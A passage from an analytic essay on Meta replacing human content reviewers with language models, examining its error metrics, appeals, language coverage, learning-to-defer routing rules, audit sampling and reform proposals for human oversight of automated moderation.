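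In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta hoped to raise the share to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Summaries of the report differ on when the models replaced the first half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, but Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* puts it in 2026. The later date fits better with Meta's statement in March that it was still experimenting with these systems.

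Software already made most of Meta's moderation decisions, so half of all review requests is far fewer than half of all decisions. But those requests include the doubtful posts that classifiers used to pass to people, and many of these now go to a language model.

According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, contractors are the first to lose work because Meta is not renewing its contracts with some of the companies that employ them. The change could save billions of dollars a year, but Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites the quality of the decisions.

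Before an AI system makes real decisions, Meta compares it with its most experienced reviewers. Meta says it deploys the system only once it has consistently performed better than current methods. In early tests, AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. These improvements are substantial, but Meta's published examples concern scams, solicitation and impersonation, which usually aim to deceive or sell. None concerns political satire or reporting on violence, the kinds of speech at issue in the Colombian and Pakistani cases.

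Meta reports that its AI systems as a whole make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. The value of these figures depends on how Meta counts a mistake.

### What Meta counts as a mistake

In December 2025 Meta published definitions of two measures. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision in the usual way, as the share of actions that were correct. To estimate it, people label samples of the content Meta acted on. Two people may check an item, with a third settling any disagreement. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how Meta then estimates the number of wrongful removals. It measures precision separately for different types of violation, uses each result to estimate how many actions of that type were mistaken, and adds up the estimates.

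Both measures count a removal as a mistake only if it was wrong under Meta's own policies, so a removal that correctly applies a bad rule does not count. They also cover only what Meta removed, so a threat that stays up, like the images of the journalist, does not affect either one.

Meta prefers to present its mistakes as a share of everything users post. In the third quarter of 2025, it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). That total includes a vast number of posts that no system had any reason to remove, so precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative. Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, reported that precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. Up to one removal in ten on Facebook, and about one in eight on Instagram,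 may have been wrong.

Even these percentages mostly describe spam. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of spam items on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million spam items with 95% precision and 10 million items for incitement with 60% precision. Overall precision would be about 94%, although four in ten of the removals for incitement would be wrong.

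A quarterly figure can also hide a short failure. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The announcement does not explain what went wrong, which users it affected or whether they got their posts back.

In its statements about the 13% improvement, Meta does not say whether the test used its published definition of precision. It also does not give the human reviewers' error rate, without which nobody can work out how many mistakes the AI makes. Suppose reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. A system that found 10% more violations would correctly remove 990 posts instead of 900. If "13% fewer mistakes" refers to the number of wrongful removals, that number would fall from 100 to 87. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, the share would fall from 10%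 to 8.7%, and the system would wrongly remove about 94 posts. Either would be an improvement, but most of the wrongful removals would remain.

The figures may not describe the system Meta will use in future either. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report. Meta's statement refers only to "these systems", without naming a model, and test results for one model may not hold for another.

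### Appeals and smaller languages

An average improvement is compatible with worse decisions on exactly the posts that users are most likely to contest. These invented figures show how:

| | Routine posts | Posts that depend on context | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts judged | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes by reviewers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Mistakes by AI | 37 | 50 | 87 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 25% more on posts that depend on context. If users whose jokes or news reports were misunderstood appeal more often than spammers do, the increase in mistakes on context-dependent posts matters more for appeals. Meta has not published results that would show whether anything like this happens.

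Meta says that people will make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account, but its March statement does not promise this for appeals about posts. Users can still appeal, and Ekonomichna Pravda notes that human moderators generally handle these appeals. In the EU, the rule against deciding complaints solely by automated means limits how far Meta can change that.

Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. This could greatly help people whose posts no reviewer could read. But coverage means only that a system can process a language, and Meta gives no accuracy figures by language. The 98% is also a share of people, not posts, so someone who speaks Spanish and an indigenous language could count as covered because of the Spanish, even if the systems can't process anything they write in the indigenous language.

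Meta estimates precision from samples in "multiple languages" and considers the result representative of the world. A language with few speakers would barely affect a global average, so they could face a high error rate without any visible change in the published figure.

### What employees describe

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises accounts that Meta employees gave to the Guardian in November. They said that the AI struggled with nuance and with languages other than English, that harmless posts were being removed, and that some teams had only half or two thirds of their former staff. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that those teams no longer existed.

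Meta replied with its test results and pointed out that users can appeal. This answers only part of the criticism, because a system could make fewer mistakes and still become worse at correcting them. The employees also described what happens after a mistake, and one said it had become much harder to reach someone able to help, even for people who know somebody at Meta.

The employees were anonymous, and they may judge the replacement harshly because they are watching colleagues lose their jobs. Their accounts cannot show how common the mistakes are. But they know first-hand about the disbanded teams and unanswered messages, and Meta's accuracy figures do not contradict what they say about them.

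A Reuters investigation in August gives another reason for caution about the pace of the change. Meta had explored cutting many teams across the company by as much as 60%, with small groups of staff supervising AI, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Mark Zuckerberg dropped a planned second wave of layoffs after staff objected and the AI produced disappointing results, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. The plan's failure shows that Meta's leaders had recently overestimated how quickly AI could replace employees, but it isn't evidence that AI moderates badly, because the plan concerned the company's work in general.

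The Oversight Board's leaders think Meta's new AI systems could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and spare reviewers from some terrible material (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). But they ask Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and argue that independent oversight is necessary whether people or AI do the moderating.

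### Old failures with new reviewers

AI review could help with two of the three tests. If Meta's results hold up, AI review will make fewer mistakes in initial decisions. Users may also get reasons more easily, because an AI assistant Meta introduced in March can tell them why Meta removed their content. Those reasons will be useful only if they match the actual decision, and the Oversight Board has stressed that the assistant's answers must be consistent with Meta's policies.

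Replacing contractors also makes it clearer who is responsible, because Meta can no longer blame a removal on a careless reviewer at another company. But Meta still needs to answer to someone, and the Board can assess the new systems properly only if Meta shares the evidence.

The earlier cases suggest that some problems would remain. A language model might have recognised the Colombian cartoon as satire, which the people who banked it did not. But the more serious failure was that staff then left an alert unresolved for a month. A more accurate model would not have resolved the alert, and teams that have lost half their members may take even longer to do so.

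In the Pakistani case, a language model could have considered the whole speech every time the software flagged it, and would probably have given much the same answer each time, so there would not have been 45 separate chances to make a mistake. But if the model had misread the speech once, it would probably have misread it again, with no second reviewer to disagree.

That disagreement also helps a platform find its mistakes. Meta's software could detect the fault in the bank that held the cartoon only because reviewers had judged the image independently and reversed 98% of the appealed removals. If the model that approved an image for the bank also decided the appeals, it would tend to uphold the removals, and the circuit breaker would probably not trip. Meta's reversal rate would fall, which would look like an improvement to outsiders.

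## What a combined system needs in practice

Human review can reduce a platform's mistakes or add to them, depending on which posts reviewers receive and how they treat them. Take an invented example in which users upload a million posts in a day and 10,000 of them break a rule. The machine sorts the posts like this:

| What the machine does | Posts that break a rule | Innocent posts |
|---|---|---|
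| Removes them | 5,000 | 250 |
| Sends them to reviewers | 4,000 | 36,000 |
| Leaves them up | 1,000 | 953,750 |

Nine in ten of the 40,000 posts in the queue follow the rules. If reviewers catch 90% of the violations and wrongly remove 5% of the posts that follow the rules, they make 3,600 correct removals and 1,800 wrong ones. They judge 94.5% of the queue correctly, but a third of their removals are mistakes.

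If reviewers begin to defer to the machine and uphold 15% of the innocent flags, wrong removals rise to 5,400. Even if deference also led them to catch every violation, they would make 400 more correct removals and 3,600 more wrong ones.

Deference on this scale can make review worse than no review. If the platform ignored the queue and left all 40,000 posts up, it would make 4,000 mistakes, all of them missed violations. Careful reviewers make 2,200 mistakes (400 missed violations and 1,800 wrong removals), while deferential ones make 5,800. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, review is worse than ignoring the queue once reviewers wrongly uphold more than 10% of flags on innocent posts. For a platform that considers a missed violation three times as bad as a wrong removal, that threshold rises to 30%.

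Time is the other constraint. At 18 seconds per post, the average for the Snapchat moderators in Calabrese's experiment, reviewing the queue takes 200 hours. If the platform has only 100 hours, it could keep that pace and review a random half of the queue, which would produce 1,800 correct removals and 900 wrong ones. Or it could review the whole queue at 9 seconds per post. If haste raised the rate of wrongly upheld flags from 5% to 15%, reviewers would make 3,600 correct removals and 5,400 wrong ones. Compared with reviewing a random half, they would remove two and a half more innocent posts for each additional violation. The platform would do better to choose carefully which half of the queue to review.

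### Choosing which posts people review

Methods for making this choice are known as learning to defer. In the formulation given by *AI, Meet Human* (2024), the system adds up the machine's expected mistakes on the posts it decides and people's expected mistakes on the posts it hands over, then looks for the division with the lowest total. If reviewers' time also has a price, a post should go to a person when

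(*M* − *H*) × *C* > *R*

Here *M* is the machine's chance of getting this post wrong, *H* is the reviewer's chance, *C* is the cost of a mistake and *R* is the cost of a review. Suppose the machine has a 20% chance of misjudging the village video and a reviewer has a 5% chance. If a mistake costs $10 and a review costs $1, review saves an average of $1.50 in mistakes, which is more than it costs. If deferring to the machine raises the reviewer's chance of error to 15%, the saving falls to 50 cents and the review is no longer worth paying for.

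The answer depends heavily on *C*, and setting *C* is partly a moral judgement. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake, and based the cost of a mistake on the business a company loses when customers leave. By that measure, wrongly removing the village video costs almost nothing unless it drives customers away. A platform could include the harm to the uploader, but someone would have to put a figure on that harm and defend the figure.

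The formula also treats each post separately, although all posts compete for the same reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures for Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Every post that joins the queue delays others, and harmful posts may stay up while they wait. Their method therefore sends a post for review only if

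*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

In this rule, *r* is the harm per period that the platform should expect if it keeps or removes the post without review, whichever is expected to do less harm. *ℓ* is the post's lifetime, *Q* is the number of similar posts already waiting, and *β* is a setting that weighs harm against delay. The system can send reviewers posts with little at stake when the queue is short, but as the queue grows, it reserves their time for posts where a review would prevent more harm.

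Fixed thresholds cannot adjust in this way, so they leave reviewers idle when few doubtful posts arrive and overwhelm them during a crisis. Lykouris and Weng point out a second fault, that an average score hides how much posts of the same type vary. Mild insults may all be close to the threshold, so wrongly keeping or removing one does little harm. Footage of armed attacks may include both propaganda and evidence of war crimes, so reviewing it is more valuable even if its average score is further from the threshold.

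In one of their simulations, staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two. The new rule performed close to a benchmark that took limited capacity into account, while rules that ignored the length of the queue did much worse. But the simulation had two types of post and reviewers who never made mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also assumes perfect reviewers, to isolate the effects of thresholds and budgets. This assumption matters because the invented platform above would gain from sending 40,000 posts to careful reviewers but lose from sending them to deferential ones. A platform therefore has to measure *H* for its own reviewers, and measure it again when the queue grows, because hurried reviewers may defer more.

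### When the machine is confidently wrong

The simplest way to use reviewers is to send them the posts that the machine classifies with the least confidence. This method misses high-confidence errors, such as the score of 0.97 for the village video. In the invented example, the machine removed 250 innocent posts, all with high confidence, so this method would send none of them to a reviewer.

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, measured the problem in accounting software, where bookkeepers check how a model has categorised transactions. When people reviewed the 20% of transactions with the lowest confidence scores, they did not see 36.3% of the predictions that needed correcting. Choosing transactions using a separate estimate of whether the model was right, trained on the bookkeepers' past decisions, reduced this to 29.1%. That is a useful improvement, but it still leaves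 many errors unreviewed in a field where the right answer is usually less contested than in moderation.

Bachar and colleagues' tests on moderation show that using a poor confidence measure to choose items for human review can cost more than having no review. With GPT-4o mini and a set of English texts, the best simple measure of confidence sent 331 items to reviewers, at an estimated total cost of $132. Accepting all the model's decisions without review would have cost $127. Their own method, which combines several signals, sent 148 items and cost $38. The formula behind these estimates credits each caught mistake twice, which overstates the savings from review, but even so the simple measure cost more than no review.

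On short videos, the combined method reduced costs for some models, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite it cost $45, compared with $42 for never asking a person. A platform would therefore have to test a routing method separately on videos before relying on it for cases like the village attack.

Bachar and colleagues also have the model output the reason for its uncertainty. If evidence is missing, for example because the model cannot process the speech in a video, a senior reviewer may be able to supply it. If the policy does not cover the case, the case should go to the people who write the policy, because a reviewer would only be guessing.

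Disagreement between models is another possible signal. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested this with five copies of one language model, which judged 1,000 items from a hate speech dataset. Each copy had different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The paper measured how well several signals identified the quarter of items that had divided human annotators most, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single copy's stated confidence scored 0.61, the split in the copies' votes scored 0.66, and a measure that also compared the reasons they gave scored 0.72.

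Wawer and Chudziak recommend human review especially when five copies of one model give similar reasons but reach opposite verdicts, which may indicate a conflict of values that better data would not settle. But they measured disagreement among people, which is different from machine error. The copies can also share a blind spot, and then they will agree and nothing will prompt a review.

Such mistakes can persist because reviewers label only what the system sends them. In another of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, a routing rule never sent reviewers any posts of one type, 95% of which were harmful, so the system never learned to remove them. Their remedy reserves a place at the front of the queue for a post whose label would help the system learn. But it chooses posts that the system registers as uncertain, so a platform also needs to check some decisions at random to find mistakes the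 system made with confidence.

### Auditing decisions that nobody contested

In a random audit, every decision has a known chance of selection, whatever its score and whether or not anyone appealed. Staff then judge the selected posts again, ideally without seeing the first verdict. The number of decisions they need to check is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

where *p* is the expected error rate, *e* is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, *n* is about 1,825. This number hardly changes whether the platform made 100,000 decisions or 100 million. At three minutes per decision, the audit would take about 91 hours, less than half of what the invented platform spends on its queue in a day.

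A sample of 1,825 works well for the machine's removals, of which 4.8% are wrong in the example. Upheld and dismissed flags need their own samples, because reviewers may make mistakes very different from the machine's.

Posts that the machine left up are much harder to audit. Only 1,000 of the 954,750 in the example break a rule, so a sample of 1,825 would contain about two violations. Estimating the share that break a rule to within a fifth of its true value, the precision used in the audit of removals, would require a sample of about 100,000 posts.

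*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) proposes stratified sampling to reduce the number of posts an auditor must review. The auditor groups posts by classifier score, samples more heavily where violations are likely, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 missed violations are among the 50,000 unflagged posts with the highest scores. A sample of 2,000 from that group would find about 36, each counted as 25 when estimating the total. The auditor must still sample the low-scoring group, because it contains the violations that the classifier rated least likely to be violations.

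Language models can do much of the labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that combines probability sampling with labels from a language model to produce daily prevalence estimates with margins of error. This makes frequent audits affordable, but a model that makes the same errors as the moderation system will not detect them. People therefore need to check the model's labels against carefully judged examples.

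Small groups of users need their own samples. If a language accounts for 0.5% of removals, a general sample of 1,825 will include about nine of them, too few to reveal even a serious problem. According to leaked Meta documents cited by the EFF, the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. For a language with a 20% error rate, checking about 246 decisions would give an estimate to within five percentage points. Checking 1,825 decisions in each of the EU's 24 official languages, 43,800 in all, would take people who can read those languages about 2,200 hours. Dialects and groups such as journalists or transgender users also need their own samples, though a platform may not know who belongs to these groups and might invade their privacy by trying to find out.

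Auditors who share the platform's rulebook and training may also share its errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose a partial check that needs no sample. The three, who work at Meta, treat successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. A platform has missed its own target if

(1 − *ε*) × *R* ÷ *D* > *b*

Here *D* is the number of removals, *R* is the number of those the platform later reversed, and *b* is the highest error rate it said it would accept. *ε* is the share of reversals made for reasons other than admitting a mistake, such as goodwill. If a platform makes a million removals, reverses 47,000 and has promised an error rate below 3%, it has broken its promise unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were made for such other reasons.

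The check works even though people who appeal are unrepresentative, because uncontested mistakes could only raise the true error rate. For the same reason, the check cannot show that a platform is doing well. Platform B, the invented example from the discussion of reversal rates, reversed 1.2% of its removals, so it would appear to meet a 3% target although 20% of its removals were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested the method on real data. The EU's Digital Services Act does not currently require platforms to commit to an error rate in advance, so outsiders could apply the method there only if a platform volunteered a target.

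### What reformers propose

Griffin and Stallman, who prefer systemic supervision, make four proposals. Policy experts should review representative samples of decisions. The system should show them what triggered a flag, and their feedback should train it to make distinctions, such as between news about terrorism and recruitment material. Decisions with serious consequences, especially the loss of an account, should get more thorough review. Expert staff should also move people and computing power to current risks, such as political misinformation before a close election, and watch for users who coordinate to abuse the complaint system.

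The EFF made eight recommendations in July 2026. Six concern companies, which should:

- use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them
- disclose when and how they use it
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones, in languages with little training data and among vulnerable groups
- let users appeal to a person and supply context
- assess and report the effects of moderation on human rights
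- hold outside suppliers to the same principles

The other two recommendations are that lawmakers should not make automated moderation compulsory, directly or in effect, and should not dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression. Large platforms are currently far from following the first recommendation. The demand for human appeals also conflicts with Griffin and Stallman's position that a person need not examine every complaint.

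The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) draws on the Board's cases. It recommends telling users whether a person or a machine removed their post, letting them add context when they appeal, continually testing how well systems work for the users most at risk, and giving outside researchers access to data.

These proposals mostly concern what institutions should do. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) identify four conditions that an individual overseer needs to meet. The person must be able to change the outcome (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be able to pay attention and act on their own decision (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). They argue that someone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the result.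 So a platform should not blame a reviewer who could not read the village video's caption. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that motivating and satisfying work may encourage the right intentions.

Together, the proposals come down to six practical requirements:

| Requirement | Test it mainly serves | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time for each decision | Correction | Sterz and colleagues |
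| Relevant information, including the user's account | Correction; reasons and a hearing | All four |
| Authority to overrule the machine | Correction; reasons and a hearing | Sterz and colleagues; EFF |
| Reversals that reach the database and the model | Correction, including for users who never appeal | Griffin and Stallman; Oversight Board |
| Stronger review for account bans | Correction; reasons and a hearing | Griffin and Stallman |
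| Scrutiny from outside the company | An identifiable party who answers | EFF; Oversight Board |

### Time and information

Sterz and colleagues warn that time pressure can prevent overseers from learning what they need to know, and that exhaustion weakens their attention. There is little evidence on how much time moderators need, and Calabrese's experiment did not test strict time limits. A platform could test them by giving different teams different limits and adding posts with known answers to their queues. Another ten seconds for each of the 40,000 posts in the invented queue would add 111 hours of work a day. The platform could save those hours by sending fewer posts for review, but that would leave more violations up.

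Users are willing to explain their posts when a platform makes it easy. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta let people who appealed against hate speech removals say why they had posted the content. In February 2024 it received more than seven million such appeals, and eight in ten users chose to add context. A third of those said the post was a joke and a fifth said it was meant to raise awareness. The Board does not report whether these users won their appeals more often, so the figures show that users want to be heard but not that their explanations corrected mistakes. Users also picked a category, which gave them much less room to explain than the text box Meta later promised the European Commission.

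Reading explanations also takes time. If reviewers spent ten more seconds on each of those 5.6 million appeals, Meta would need roughly 100 more full-time staff for that one policy. Some users will lie about their intentions, so reviewers have to weigh an explanation against the post itself.

The order in which reviewers see information may matter too. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting people form a judgement before they see the machine's output, which can otherwise anchor that judgement. A platform can easily hide the score and the suggested rule, but reviewers will still know that software flagged everything in the queue. Mixing in some unflagged posts would make it harder to rely on that knowledge. These measures would slow the work, and reviewers would benefit less from correct suggestions. Explanations shown afterwards would still have to be accurate and add something new, as the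 experiments with highlights and written reasons showed.

### Authority to overrule the machine

Reviewers have little authority to restore content if they are penalized for doing so. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must write a report whenever they overrule a system may avoid overruling it, even when they think it is wrong. Requiring a short reason for upholding a flag as well would remove that incentive and give the user an explanation. At 15 seconds each, these reasons would add about 167 hours of work to the invented queue, so a platform might require them only for removals and appeals.

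The Oversight Board's Al-Shifa Hospital case shows what can happen when nobody has a chance to use such authority. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content from Israel and Gaza. Software removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at the hospital, then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score. No human reviewed either decision. This is a single case from an emergency, but the appeal clearly repeated the method used for the original removal.

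Giving reviewers more authority also makes decisions less consistent, and reviewers will sometimes restore real violations. Counting how often they overrule the machine, as Wagner's criteria would suggest, does not show whether they are right to do so.

Speed and self-assurance are poor guides to a reviewer's accuracy. Sinha and Pandey built a profile that gave bookkeepers higher scores for working quickly, consistently and with few second thoughts. Colleagues later let stand 68.8% of the corrections made by high scorers, compared with 98.7% for low scorers. Colleagues can be wrong too, so this is not a pure measure of accuracy, but it suggests that platforms should not reward reviewers for looking decisive. Posts for which the right decision is already known are a better test. If they made up 2% of the hypothetical queue, they would take four hours of reviewers' time a day in total.

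### Reversals that reach the database and the model

The Colombian cartoon is the strongest argument for this requirement, since Meta's software kept removing copies despite 210 successful appeals. Correcting the database is fairly simple in principle. Once the platform has confirmed that an image breaks no rules, it can delete the hash, restore every copy and cancel the penalties. A mistaken reversal would also affect every copy, so a second person should check each reversal first, at least for material as dangerous as terrorist propaganda.

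A classifier is harder to correct, because one new example among millions may have no noticeable effect. Staff may have to find the pattern behind a mistake and collect more examples of it. In one of the Oversight Board's early cases, software had removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms despite the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta improved the software's ability to recognise such context. Over 30 days in 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

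This is good evidence that one case can lead to a correction for people who never appealed. It does not show how many of the 2,500 posts were innocent or whether reviewers judged them correctly. The change also moved work from software to people, so a platform that makes many such changes will need more reviewers or a way to send them fewer other posts.

### Stronger review for account bans

A banned user can lose an income, contacts and years of posts, and the size of that harm is the main reason to take extra care with bans. There is little evidence on how often bans are wrong, because platforms rarely give dispute bodies the content they need to check these decisions.

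Griffin and Stallman want whoever hears such an appeal to communicate with the user. If a classifier contributed to a mistaken ban, they also want that person to make sure staff correct the examples the classifier learned from. The cost looks manageable if only serious cases qualify. A platform that heard 10,000 appeals a month and spent half an hour on each would need about 31 full-time staff.

The number would be far higher if every spammer could claim a hearing, so Griffin and Stallman suggest exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts. But a blanket exception would also shut out people who lost their accounts to hackers, or who opened a second account only to ask for help. A quick identity check before the hearing could separate many of them from spammers, though users would have to hand over more personal data.

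### Scrutiny from outside the company

A platform could meet the other five requirements without being accountable to anyone outside the company. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025), which summarises a discussion among members of this alliance of companies, academics and rights groups, calls for continuous monitoring, independent evaluation and openness about error rates. Outsiders could check a platform's claims only if it published its error targets in advance, matched reversals to the removals they overturned, and reported audit results by policy and language with margins of error. An outside body should also select some of the samples, because a company that chooses the cases can leave out its worst ones.

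Some evidence suggests that outside pressure changes what companies do, as with the Colombian cartoon and Meta's appeal form. Dispute bodies also reverse many platform decisions, including those in 52% of the disputes resolved in one period covered by eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. These examples do not show that scrutiny reduces a platform's overall error rate, which nobody outside the companies has been able to measure.

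Independent audits cost money and may expose private posts or help people evade detection. Secure access for approved researchers can limit this exposure, but removed posts sometimes contain sensitive material about people who never agreed to its use. The greater danger is that governments could influence moderation indirectly, through standards that companies then build into their systems, as participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion warned. A regulator can reduce that risk by checking whether a platform applies its published rules accurately and hears appeals fairly, and by letting a more public process settle what lawful speech the rules should allow.
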